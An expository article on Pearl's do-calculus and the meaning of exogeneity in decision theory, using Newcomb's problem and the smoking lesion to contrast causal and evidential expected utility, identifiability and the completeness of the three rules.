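# Do-calculus and exogeneity in decision problems: when choosing an act leaves a correlated prediction unchanged

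## Newcomb's problem, causal graphs and two ways to compute expected utility

Do-calculus is a set of rules for calculating, from a diagram of causes and effects, how probable an event would be if someone set a variable in the diagram to a chosen value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed it in the 1990s. Its main users are researchers who want to know what a treatment or policy would do but have only records of what people happened to do. Decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty, has adopted these tools because an agent weighing an act also wants to know what would follow from it.

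The tools matter most where an act is correlated with something it does not cause. People who carry umbrellas get rained on more often than people who do not, but leaving the umbrella at home does not change the weather. The act is evidence about something the agent cannot influence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes that evidence into account because it ranks acts by expected utility conditional on the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) leaves it out and ranks acts by what they would bring about. How much the two theories differ depends on whether the decision is exogenous, which in the loosest sense means that nothing else in the model determines it.

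### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960. An agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. In the first published discussion, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks the reader to imagine a predictor with a long record of correct forecasts and no known error.

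Write A for the decision, with A=1 for taking one box and A=2 for taking both, and S for the prediction, with the same numbering. The payoffs are then:

| | Predictor expected one box (S=1) | Predictor expected both (S=2) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box (A=1) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both (A=2) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states the problem's assumptions. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. The agent then has ample time to think and reconsider, and cares only about the money from this one episode. The predictor is equally likely to be right whether the agent takes one box or two, and nothing the agent knows privately, such as an early leaning towards one box, is a reason to revise that probability.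 This last condition keeps the choice informative about the prediction until the agent chooses. The predictor need only be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Neal argues, against philosophers who regard the problem as science fiction, that present-day methods could reach that level.

The argument for taking one box treats the choice as evidence about the prediction. An agent who takes only the opaque box will very likely find the million in it, because the predictor very likely foresaw that choice. For the same reason, an agent who takes both boxes will very likely leave with $1,000. Most past one-boxers became millionaires and most two-boxers did not, so taking both boxes seems a strange choice for someone who only wants money. One-boxers can add that their reasoning uses only probabilities, whereas their opponents rely on the notion of a cause, which philosophers have long found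 hard to define.

The case for taking both boxes is that the agent's choice can no longer affect their contents. If the million is there, taking both yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it is not, $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both therefore dominates, meaning that it is better in each column of the table. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the agent has a friend who helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice is better. The friend will signal to take both whatever the boxes contain, so the agent knows the advice without waiting for it. Two-boxers reply that one-boxers are richer because the predictor offered them a better pair of options to begin with. Similarly, business class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but not because they bought the more expensive ticket.

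Dominance reasoning works only if the states in the columns of the decision table are independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Her argument is bad because studying changes her chance of passing. CDT and EDT disagree about what kind of independence is needed. CDT requires that the act have no influence on the states, and Newcomb's problem meets that condition. EDT requires that the act be probabilistically irrelevant to them, which fails in Newcomb's problem because choice and prediction are correlated.

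### The smoking lesion and the common cause

A choice can be correlated with something it does not influence if both have a common cause. The usual illustration is the smoking lesion. In the 1950s it became widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than other people. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* recounts that tobacco companies promoted the idea that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. The thought experiment similarly supposes that a lesion makes people more prone to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer, while smoking itself is pleasant and harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking and believes all this has to decide whether to quit. Smoking would be bad news, because smokers are more likely to have the lesion, but quitting would not change whether they have it.

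Most people find CDT's advice to smoke easier to accept here than its advice to take both boxes. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses the lesion as a teaching example for that reason. Both problems fit the same causal graph. Let C be the disposition, which is the lesion in the medical case and whatever the predictor detects about the agent in Newcomb's problem. Let A be the act, S the state (the cancer in the medical case and the prediction in Newcomb's problem), and U the agent's utility. The arrows are C → A, C → S, A → U and S → U. The last two mean that A and S together determine U.

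In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act (A) to the prediction (S) because, as Sjölander notes, the prediction comes first. No arrow runs from S to A because the agent does not know the prediction and cannot respond to it. In the lesion case, there is no arrow from smoking (A) to cancer (S) because the problem stipulates that smoking does not cause cancer. Sjölander relaxes this assumption and lets smoking do some harm, which adds a causal route but leaves the correlation through the lesion in place.

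The shared graph hides a difference in how well C is defined. A doctor could in principle test for a lesion, but Newcomb's problem includes almost no detail about what C is. Sjölander's graph of the problem splits C into background traits, such as age and education, and the agent's decision theory, with arrows from both to the prediction.

### Reading the graph

The vocabulary that follows is standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets it out in full.

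An arrow represents direct causation, so C → A means that the lesion influences smoking without going through any other variable in the graph. A path is a chain of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point, so A ← C → S is a path. A descendant of A is a variable you can reach by following arrows forward from A. U is a descendant of A, but S and C are not, so they are non-effects of A. A back-door path starts with an arrow into A, and A ← C → S is the only one between the decision and the prediction. The graphs have no cycles, so no variable is its own descendant.

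A collider is a variable on a path at which two arrows meet, as U does on A → U ← S. Colliders need special treatment because learning the value of a common effect can make independent causes dependent. Suppose the predictor tossed a coin, so that the prediction was independent of the choice. Whether the prediction is right is an effect of both, so anyone who learned that it was right could infer the prediction from the choice.

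d-separation turns these notions into a test. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that belongs to Z, or a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants belongs to Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. In the common-cause graph, C on its own d-separates A from S: it blocks A ← C → S by standing in the middle, and the unobserved collider U blocks the other path. If Z is empty, the path through C stays open.

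The causal Markov condition connects the graph with probabilities. It states that variables which Z d-separates are probabilistically independent given Z. Here that means

P(s|a, c) = P(s|c)

or, in the medical story, that for someone who already knows whether a person has the lesion, the smoking carries no further information about cancer. For Pearl the condition is a theorem about systems in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term, with the error terms independent of one another. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, who wrote the other influential book on the subject, treat it more as an empirical assumption, and one that experimenters rely on whenever they infer from a randomised trial that a drug works. The condition licenses independence only. An open path permits a correlation without guaranteeing one, so the predictor's accuracy has to come into Newcomb's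 problem as a separate stipulation.

An equivalent way to state the condition is that the joint probability breaks up into one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(c, a, s, u) = P(c) × P(a|c) × P(s|c) × P(u|a, s)

### Intervening on the decision

To intervene on the decision, written do(a), is to set A to the value a by a process that overrides its usual causes and disturbs nothing else. On the graph this deletes every arrow into A, here just C → A. In the factorisation it removes the factor for A:

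P(c, s, u|do(a)) = P(c) × P(s|c) × P(u|a, s)

For a graph of any size, we likewise multiply the factors of all the variables except the one that the intervention sets, and assign probability zero to any combination in which that variable has another value. Pearl calls this the truncated factorisation. Statisticians also call it the g-formula or the manipulated density (*Causal Structure Learning*, 2017). The rule relies on the substantial assumption that intervening does not change the factors for C, S and U.

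The notation can mislead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, do(a) is not an event in the original probability space, so P(s|do(a)) is not a conditional probability in the ordinary sense. It is the probability of s in the altered model. Conditioning, by contrast, stays in the original model with all its arrows, and asks how probable s is among the cases where the act occurs. The two quantities look alike once written out:

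P(s|a) = Σ_c P(c|a) × P(s|c)

P(s|do(a)) = Σ_c P(c) × P(s|c) = P(s)

Both calculations average over the possible dispositions and differ only in the weights. Observing the act changes the probability of the disposition and therefore of the prediction, whereas setting the act changes neither. Conditioning divides the full joint distribution by P(a). Intervening divides it by P(a|c), which is a form of the rule that *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives for graphs in general. If the disposition makes no difference to the act, P(a|c) equals P(a) and the two operations give the same result.

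For example, low air pressure causes both low barometer readings and storms, so someone who sees the needle drop should expect a storm. Pushing the needle down gives no reason to expect one, because it removes the arrow from pressure to reading in the causal graph. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bases a small learning problem on this example, in which a dog can press a button that sets the barometer high, making the reading useless as an indicator of pressure.

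### The two formulas

Both decision theories multiply the utility of each outcome by a probability and add up the products. EDT takes the probability from conditioning:

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s|a) × U(a, s)

CDT, in the version that uses Pearl's operator, takes it from intervening:

EU(a) = Σ_s P(s|do(a)) × U(a, s)

CDT and EDT use the same utilities, so they can disagree only if they give s different weights. In the common-cause graph, P(s|do(a)) equals P(s) for every act. CDT therefore gives the columns of the payoff table the same weights in both rows, and because taking both boxes is better in each column, CDT recommends it whatever P(s) is. EDT gives the million more weight in the row for taking one box, and recommends that act if the predictor is accurate enough. In the lesion case, the same arithmetic leads CDT to recommend smoking and EDT to advise against it if the correlation is strong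 enough. In more complicated graphs, it is harder to tell when do(a) leaves a probability unchanged or when conditioning on a can replace do(a). The three rules of do-calculus are used to determine this.

Causal decision theory is older than the do-operator. In *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972, Stalnaker (1980) proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen" instead of the conditional probability of the outcome given the act. An act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, and Stalnaker wrote that "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason to act. Agents should still revise their beliefs by conditioning, so an agent who has just taken both boxes should bet against finding the million. Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*.

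Lewis criticized the noncausal theory for "an irrational policy of managing the news" and averaged instead over dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies in full what influence, if any, the available acts would have on whatever matters to the agent. Brian Skyrms separated the factors an act may influence from those it may not, and weighted the latter by their unconditional probabilities. In Newcomb's problem all these versions agree with the do-formula, because the act does not affect the prediction, which therefore enters with probability P(s). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they give equivalent recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. In 1994, Meek and Glymour proposed using causal models, which add an explicit graph and a mechanical way to get the probabilities from it.

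Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, makes the stronger claim that conditional probabilities are always the wrong quantity for choosing an act. If agents used them, patients would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. Doctors would prescribe a drug to men and to women but withhold it from patients whose sex they did not know, since a drug that helps each group can look harmful in the pooled figures when sex affects both who takes it and who recovers. In the first example, illness causes the visit, so the graph is simpler than Newcomb's, but cutting the arrow into the act again means that the choice, here staying at home, does not change the probability of illness.

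The example works well against an agent who conditions only on population statistics. It is weaker against an agent who also conditions on the symptoms, since the decision to see a doctor may then give no further evidence of the illness. Pearl also says that three decades of causal inference research have "settled this debate" by defining the relevant probability through structural causal models. That claim seems too strong, because the models only show how to compute P(s|do(a)) once someone has supplied a graph and agreed to treat the choice as an intervention. Neal, who sides with CDT, still finds no consensus on Newcomb's problem after fifty-seven years. A one-boxer can accept all the equations above and still deny that the causal formula is the one to maximise.

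## The three rules of do-calculus applied to a decision

CDT's formula contains the probability P(s|do(a)), which may describe a situation that nobody has observed. The rules of do-calculus rewrite such expressions, with the goal of removing every do so that all the remaining probabilities can be estimated from observational data. Pearl (1995) introduced the rules in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* with a farming example. Farmers fumigate their soil to kill eelworms and raise oat yields, and they insist on choosing which plots to treat. Their choices depend on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured but is strongly correlated with this year's. Comparing treated and untreated plots would therefore mix the effect of the fumigant with the state of the soil that led farmers to use it.

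### The rules and their graph surgery

Each rule involves four disjoint sets of variables. Y holds the variables whose probability we want, X those that an intervention has already set, W those we have observed, and Z those the rule operates on. Every rule requires that X and W together d-separate Y from Z after we delete certain arrows, which differ from rule to rule. The notation follows *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012).

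Rule 1 lets us ignore an observation:

P(y|do(x), z, w) = P(y|do(x), w)

We delete the arrows into X and check whether Y and Z are d-separated in the remaining graph. If they are, observing Z adds nothing to what we already know about Y. When X is empty, there are no arrows to delete, and the rule is just the causal Markov condition.

Rule 2 lets us exchange an action for an observation:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), z, w)

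We delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. The second deletion removes Z's own effects, leaving only back-door paths between Z and Y. If X and W block all of these paths, any association between Z and Y comes from Z's influence, so observing a value of Z gives the same probabilities for Y as setting Z to that value.

Rule 3 lets us delete an action:

P(y|do(x), do(z), w) = P(y|do(x), w)

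We first delete the arrows into X. We then delete the arrows into each member of Z, unless that member is still an ancestor of something in W, meaning that arrows lead forward from it to a variable we have observed. If Y and Z pass the test, intervening on Z does not change the probability of Y.

### Running the rules on the Newcomb graph

Newcomb's problem has a single decision, so Z is A, Y is the prediction S, and X is empty. The arrows are C → A, C → S, A → U and S → U.

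Rule 3 settles how the prediction responds to an intervention. Nothing has been observed, so the proviso does not apply and we delete C → A. The only path left between A and S is A → U ← S, which the unobserved collider U blocks. Hence

P(s|do(a)) = P(s)

Averaging over the dispositions gives the same answer, but Rule 3 needs no probabilities for C. The argument also extends to other graphs. Once no arrow enters A, every path from A begins with an arrow pointing away from it. If the path ends at a non-effect, the arrows must reverse direction somewhere, and the first reversal is a collider. So in any acyclic graph, as long as we have observed nothing, intervening on the decision leaves the probability of every non-effect unchanged. This is the exogeneity axiom, which is a theorem given the graph, so anyone who rejects its application to Newcomb's problem has to reject either the graph or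 the treatment of the choice as an intervention. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which proposes a rival to both CDT and EDT, similarly notes that, in arguing that CDT takes both boxes, it uses the graph only for the claim that the act has no causal influence on the prediction.

Rule 2 fails for the same pair of variables. Here we delete A → U and keep C → A, so the path A ← C → S stays open. We may not replace P(s|do(a)) with P(s|a), which is the quantity EDT uses. The rule applies again once we condition on the disposition, because C then blocks the path:

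P(s|do(a), c) = P(s|a, c)

Rule 1 then reduces this to P(s|c). Without conditioning on C, Rule 1 does not allow us to drop a from P(s|a), and it should not, because dropping a would erase the predictor's accuracy.

The rules can also be chained to find the effect of the decision on the agent's utility:

P(u|do(a)) = Σ_s P(u|do(a), s) × P(s|do(a))

= Σ_s P(u|a, s) × P(s)

The first line is ordinary probability theory. In the second, Rule 2 converts the first factor because, with A → U deleted, the only path from A to U that contains no collider is A ← C → S → U, and S blocks it. Rule 3 converts the second factor. C does not appear in the result, so someone with records of past choices, predictions and payouts could compute CDT's expected utilities without knowing what the predictor detects. Suppose that half of the past players took one box and that the predictor was right about 90% of each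 group. Then P(S=1|A=1) is 0.9 but P(S=1) is 0.5. CDT values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000, while EDT values them at $900,000 and $101,000.

Pearl calls this calculation a back-door adjustment. It works whenever we can measure a set of variables that contains no descendant of the act and blocks every back-door path from the act to the outcome. In the Newcomb graph, the prediction alone is such a set.

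### Why the rules are valid

Rule 1 follows almost directly from d-separation. Intervening on X removes the equations for X from Pearl's model and leaves another model of the same kind. Its error terms are still independent, so the d-separation test remains valid in the reduced graph.

For the other two rules, it helps to draw the intervention as a variable. *The do-calculus*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this variable I_A and gives it a single arrow, into A. Its possible values are those of A plus "off". When I_A is off, the agent's disposition influences A as usual. Otherwise, A takes the value of I_A whatever the disposition is. In the enlarged graph, P(s|do(a)) becomes P(s|I_A=a), so do(a) can be treated as an ordinary event.

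Rule 2 then applies when Y is independent of I_A given A and whatever else we have observed. Once we know that the act occurred, the probability of Y must not depend on whether the act occurred naturally or was imposed. In Newcomb's problem it does depend on this. The path from the intervention variable to the prediction is I_A → A ← C → S, and observing A opens it because A is a collider. If a player took one box and nobody intervened, the player probably has a one-boxing disposition, and the predictor probably saw it. If someone imposed the choice, the intervention explains it and we learn nothing about the disposition. Observing C as well closes the path, so Rule 2 then applies.

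Rule 3 requires Y to be independent of I_A when we do not condition on A. In the Newcomb graph, A is a collider that we no longer condition on, so it blocks the path. The prediction therefore has the same probability whether the intervention is off or sets A to either value.

The enlarged graph also explains Rule 3's proviso, which looks arbitrary in the original form. Suppose the agent gets a receipt R showing which boxes were taken, so that A → R. The receipt is evidence about the player's disposition, and hence about the prediction, only if no one imposed the player's choice. P(s|do(a), r) therefore differs from P(s|r), and we must not delete do(a). If we cut the arrow into A anyway, the graph would pass the test and the rule would give a false equation. This mistake cannot arise in the enlarged graph, because R is a descendant of the collider A and observing it opens the path from I_A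 to S. Observing later effects can also create other links between an intervention and a variable it does not affect.

It remains to show that passing the test with deleted arrows guarantees independence from I_A in the enlarged graph. Pearl gives an argument by David Galles for Rule 3. Galles supposes that the test succeeds while some path from an intervention variable to Y is open. He then takes the shortest such path and shows that it either violates one of the assumptions or contains a shorter open path.

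In 2006, Huang and Valtorta's *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* showed that Rule 1 follows from the other two. Deleting arrows never connects separated variables, so wherever Rule 1 applies, we can use Rule 2 to turn the observation into an action and then Rule 3 to delete the action. In the Newcomb graph, Rule 2 changes P(s|a, c) to P(s|do(a), c), and Rule 3 changes that to P(s|c).

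Rule 3 can be simplified too. *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019) observes that the original has no simple interpretation, because it uses an independence in one hypothetical world to equate probabilities in two others. In the version given by *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020), the rule states that interventions affect only descendants. Together with reworked forms of Rules 1 and 2, it implies all of Pearl's originals. This version is more revealing for decision theory because it shows that CDT's treatment of the prediction rests only on the idea that acts influence nothing except what is downstream of them.

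### Regimes, and whether intervening is a kind of conditioning

In place of the do-operator, the statistician Philip Dawid uses a regime indicator, which resembles the intervention variable but has no probability distribution (Dawid 2021, *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*). For a treatment T, the indicator distinguishes three regimes: the patient gets the treatment, the patient gets the control, or some outside source makes the choice. Each regime has its own probabilities for treatment and response. A decision-maker usually has data from the third regime and wants to choose between the first two, which requires an assumption about what the regimes have in common. The simplest is that the response is independent of the regime given the treatment, which is Rule 2's condition. Dawid warns that this assumption is often hard to justify.

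The indicator has no probability because it represents the decision-maker's own free choice. Dawid shows that the usual rules of conditional independence can still be applied to it, with some care. He also restricts indicators to variables on which an intervention would make sense, whereas Pearl's graphs implicitly have one for every variable. An arrow in Dawid's graphs therefore need not represent causation, and only the independences that involve a regime have causal content.

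One of Dawid's examples, the choice whether to take an umbrella, resembles Newcomb's problem. The probability of rain is the same for both acts, or P(s|do(a)) = P(s) in do-notation. Dawid finds it arguable whether a problem in which the act affects only the loss is properly a causal one. He sets such cases aside, but they are the ones that decision theorists dispute.

Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, answer Dawid with a different kind of graph, one that splits the treatment node in two. If we apply this graph to Newcomb's problem, one half is the choice the agent would naturally make, which keeps the arrow from C, and the other is the value the intervention imposes, which keeps the arrow to U. The natural choice stays correlated with the prediction, but the imposed one, which determines the payoff, does not.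 They also state an assumption that connects natural and imposed choices, which is that nothing else changes if an intervention sets a variable to the value it would have taken anyway. Without some assumption of this kind, we couldn't use records of natural choices to learn about imposed ones.

In 1995 Pearl argued that standard probability theory is too weak a language for causal questions because it cannot distinguish observing a value from setting it. Several later works dispute how much has to be added. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) describes do-calculus as building only on the rules of probability, the definition of a Bayesian network (a graph with a probability for each variable given its parents) and the definition of an intervention. *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule* (2019) draws the graph twice, once as it was when the data arose and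 once with the intervention. The two copies share every parameter except those for the variable the intervention sets, so ordinary Bayesian inference can carry information from one to the other. Neither approach refutes Pearl's point, because someone still has to specify which parts of the system an intervention leaves alone, and probability theory alone does not supply that.

The philosopher Franz Huber draws a conclusion for decision theory. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that probabilities after an intervention are themselves conditional probabilities of a certain kind. The derivation uses Rules 2 and 3. Given a variable's direct causes, setting it and observing it are equivalent, by Rule 2. Setting it does not change the probabilities of those direct causes, by Rule 3. In the Newcomb graph the only direct cause of the act is C, so

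P(s|do(a)) = Σ_c P(s|a, c) × P(c)

If we condition on all the exogenous variables instead of the direct causes, we do not need the graph, only a list of which variables are exogenous. Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a kind of EDT. The agent computes expected utility conditional on the total evidence, which often includes both the fact that the act occurs and the fact that the agent brought it about alone, by an intervention. Huber adds that expected utility calculated this way does not depend on how the agent divides up the possible states of the world, as it does in several earlier versions of CDT.

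The algebra is right, but the reconciliation is less complete than it sounds, because it moves the disagreement from the formula to the description of the choice. Conditioning on the act alone would replace P(c) with P(c|a). Huber keeps P(c) by including in the evidence that the agent is still in the same context, whichever one it is. A one-boxer will deny having that evidence. Someone whose choice comes from a disposition in the usual way has learned that A=a with the intervention variable off, and conditioning on that gives EDT's answer.

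### When the records do not determine the answer

The rules are useful only if they lead to something we can compute. Pearl calls a causal effect identifiable if the graph and the probabilities of the observed variables determine it uniquely. To show that an effect is not identifiable, we only need to find two models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities but different values for the effect.

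Suppose we don't know whether smoking causes cancer in the smoking lesion case. The graph now has an arrow A → S as well as the hidden common cause C. Suppose also that the records show that half the population smokes, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. Two different models would produce these records. In the first, the lesion does nothing and smoking raises the risk of cancer from 10% to 90%. In the second, half the population has the lesion, exactly those people smoke, and the lesion raises the risk from 10% to 90% while smoking is harmless. P(cancer|do(smoke)) is 0.9 in the first model but 0.5 in the second, where P(cancer|do(not smoke)) is also 0.5.

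The gap affects CDT but not EDT. Let smoking be worth 10 units of utility and let cancer cost 100. CDT recommends quitting in the first model (an expected utility of −10, against −80 for smoking) and smoking in the second (−40, against −50 for quitting). Given only the records and the graph, CDT makes no recommendation unless the agent also assigns probabilities to the two models. EDT uses P(cancer|smoke) = 0.9 from the records and recommends quitting in either case. It avoids the identifiability problem because it does not need P(cancer|do(smoke)), which the records leave undetermined.

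More data on the same two variables would not help, but data on a third might. Pearl's example is the tar in smokers' lungs, T. Assume that smoking can cause cancer only by depositing tar, and that the lesion affects tar only through smoking. The graph is then A → T → S with C behind both A and S, and the rules give the effect in three stages:

1. P(t|do(a)) = P(t|a), by Rule 2. The only back-door path from A to T runs through S, where two arrows meet.
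2. P(s|do(t)) = Σ_a′ P(s|t, a′) × P(a′), by Rules 2 and 3, because smoking status blocks the back-door path from tar to cancer.
3. P(s|do(a), t) = P(s|do(a), do(t)) = P(s|do(t)), by Rule 2 and then Rule 3. Once tar is fixed, smoking has no further effect.

Together they yield

P(s|do(a)) = Σ_t P(t|a) × Σ_a′ P(s|t, a′) × P(a′)

The lesion has dropped out, though nobody has measured it. Pearl calls this the front-door formula.

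### Completeness and its limits

In 1995 Pearl left open whether the three rules suffice to derive every identifiable effect. Two proofs in 2006 showed that they do. Huang and Valtorta had already shown that an algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists, and they derived each of its steps from the rules and ordinary probability theory. Ilya Shpitser and Pearl independently did the same with another algorithm. Their *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* extended the result in the same year to effects conditional on an observation. When their algorithm fails, it returns the part of the graph responsible, which they call a hedge. To prove that a hedge makes the effect unidentifiable, they construct two models that agree on everything observed but differ in the effect, much as in the smoking example.

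So if no sequence of rules eliminates the do-operator, no other method that relies on the same graph and the same observed probabilities will work either. In practice we still need an algorithm, because the rules don't specify which one to try next. Whether an effect is identifiable also depends on what we assume. The 2006 results assume nothing about the form of the equations, and an effect that is unidentifiable in general may become identifiable if, say, all the relationships are linear. The 2006 results also concern exact probabilities, which in practice means very large samples.

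Pearl wrote in 2012 that these proofs had laid the identification problem "to rest". That is true when the joint distribution of all the observed variables is available, as the proofs assume. In *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects*, Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash (2023) showed that the rules are also complete for certain combinations of observational and experimental data. But in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026) found that the rules are not complete when the data come in arbitrary fragments. They also gave what they believe is the first general definition of completeness, which the 2006 results satisfy. It requires that every effect the available distributions determine be derivable from them by the rules and standard probability manipulations.

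Kivva and colleagues' counterexample has four observed variables. X and Z share a hidden cause, X influences W, and Z influences T. Suppose we know the joint distributions of X and Z, of X and T, and of Z and W, but have never observed all four variables together, and we want the joint distribution of W and T. The three known distributions determine it uniquely, and we can find it by solving linear equations, but the rules cannot derive it. Any derivation uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it would have to produce a single formula, built from those operations, that works for every model. In one family of simple models, the association between W and T equals the product of two measured associations (X with T, and Z with W) divided by the association between X and Z. When X and Z are independent, this formula divides zero by zero, even though W and T still have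 a definite joint distribution. Kivva and colleagues prove that no other formula of this type avoids the problem. The example involves no interventions, so the weakness lies in symbolic derivation more than in the treatment of causes.

None of these theorems shows that the graph is right. Pearl says the method's basic limitation is that its results rest on the causal assumptions in the graph, which observational studies usually cannot test. The strongest assumptions are the missing arrows. In a published comment on the 1995 paper, the statisticians D. R. Cox and Nanny Wermuth wrote that doubt about such assumptions makes epidemiologists cautious, wisely in their view, about calling a risk factor a cause. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) says a graph is justified only if what happens under the interventional regime is related to what happens under the observational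 regime in the way the graph represents.

In Newcomb's problem, a record of choices and predictions fits the common-cause graph and a graph with a single arrow from act to prediction (A → S) equally well. On the second graph, Rule 2 gives P(s|do(a)) = P(s|a), and CDT would take one box. The prediction comes before the act, which rules out the second graph but does not settle which variable the agent should treat as set by the intervention. Sjölander points out that if the agent's decision theory influences the prediction, intervening on that theory could change the prediction too, and the predictor might remain accurate. In a graph where the theory influences both the act and the prediction, Rule 3 lets us delete an intervention on the act, but not one on the theory.

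## What it means for a decision to be exogenous

The decision in Newcomb's problem is exogenous in one sense of the word but not in two others. Each sense amounts to a statement about the decision A:

- *Uncaused*: no arrow in the graph points into A.
- *Unconfounded*: P(y|do(a)) = P(y|a), where y is the variable we want to know about.
- *The exogeneity axiom*: P(s|do(a)) = P(s) for every non-effect s.

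Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, calls a variable exogenous, or uncaused, if no other variable in the model causes it, directly or indirectly. Whether a decision is exogenous therefore depends on what the model includes. If we add the agent's upbringing as a cause of the decision, the decision is no longer exogenous, although nothing about the agent has changed.

In *Exogeneity Revisited*, Pearl (2010) argues for the equation P(y|do(a)) = P(y|a). The equation relates the decision to one particular variable, so a decision can be unconfounded with one variable and confounded with another.

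The label "exogeneity axiom" is not standard, and Stern derives the same claim from the causal Markov condition. The axiom treats the intervention variable I_A as exogenous, but not necessarily the decision A. I_A has no causes and, under the axiom, is independent of everything that is not downstream of A, while the formula allows A to have any number of causes.

### How the three statements are related

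If the graph leaves out no common causes, an uncaused decision has no back-door paths, so Rule 2 applies and the decision is unconfounded with every other variable. A decision that has causes can still be unconfounded with the prediction. Suppose a player's choice depends on their mood, while the predictor uses only their age, which is unrelated to mood. The choice then has a cause but shares none with the prediction. Even a decision that shares causes with y can satisfy the equation by coincidence, if the effects of two common causes cancel out.

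The exogeneity axiom needs none of these conditions, because Rule 3 yields it however many causes A has, as long as we have observed nothing. Now suppose that A is also unconfounded with some non-effect s. Then

P(s|a) = P(s|do(a)) = P(s)

The first equality holds because A is unconfounded with s, and the second is the exogeneity axiom. Together they imply that the decision and s are uncorrelated. So if a decision is correlated with a non-effect, the first equality must fail, because the second follows from the graph.

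This happens in Newcomb's problem. In the earlier example with a 90% accurate predictor, P(S=1|A=1) was 0.9, but P(S=1|do(A=1)) and P(S=1) were both 0.5. The table compares this case with three others.

| | Is A uncaused? | Is A unconfounded with S? | Does intervening on A leave P(s) unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random device outside the model picks the act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The act depends on a mood unrelated to anything the predictor detects | No | Yes | Yes |
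| Newcomb's problem | No | No | Yes |
| A random device picks the act, and someone then fills the box to match | Yes | Yes | No |

In the bottom row, S stands for what the person filling the box expects the agent to take, which is now an effect of the act. The "No" there is consistent with the exogeneity axiom, which covers only non-effects. The row shows that a decision with no causes can still change the probability of S, and Newcomb's problem shows that a decision with causes can leave that probability unchanged.

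### Exogeneity in econometrics

Economists often estimate the effect of X on Y from a regression, in which an error term represents everything else that influences Y. The traditional definition counts X as exogenous if it is independent of that error term, which guarantees that X is unconfounded with Y. If we leave the disposition out of a model of Newcomb's problem, it becomes part of the error terms of both the act and the prediction, so the act is not exogenous by this definition. Engle, Hendry and Richard, in *Exogeneity*, complained that nobody seemed to have defined the term unambiguously. They noted that error terms come from equations with unknown parameters, so a variable's independence from an error term may be true by construction or may be a hypothesis to test.

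Their 1983 alternative defines exogeneity in terms of parameters. Roughly, X is weakly exogenous if we can estimate the parameters we care about from the distribution of Y given X, without modelling how X is generated. It is super exogenous if those parameters also stay the same when the process generating X changes. Hendry and Santos (2010), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, point out that no process is invariant to every possible change, so the definition has to specify a class of interventions.

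The choice of class makes a large difference in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that each player's disposition fixes their act, that half of the players have each disposition, and that the predictor detects dispositions with 90% accuracy. If the share of one-boxers in the population rises, P(S=1|A=1) stays at 0.9. If someone instead secretly bribes half of the two-boxers to take one box, P(S=1|A=1) falls to about 0.63, and if the bribes reach all of them, it falls to 0.5, which is P(S=1|do(A=1)). P(S=1|A=1) is therefore invariant to changes in the mix of dispositions but not to changes in how a disposition leads to an act.

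Pearl argues that super exogeneity, properly understood, is just unconfoundedness, because holding X constant is the extreme case of changing the process that generates X. The bribes fit that reading but the stable 0.9 does not, so the two notions coincide only if the class of interventions includes those that override the usual causes of X.

A common textbook definition counts X as exogenous if the parameters of P(y|x) do not appear in P(x). Pearl objects that this makes exogeneity depend on how we write down the probabilities, which should not affect whether a decision is exogenous. For example, X and Y might have two values each. If we describe their joint distribution by the probabilities of the four combinations, every parameter of P(y|x) also appears in P(x), so X is never exogenous. If we describe the same distribution by P(X=1) and the two conditional probabilities of Y=1, P(y|x)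 and P(x) have no parameters in common, so X is always exogenous.

### Axioms on an agent's preferences

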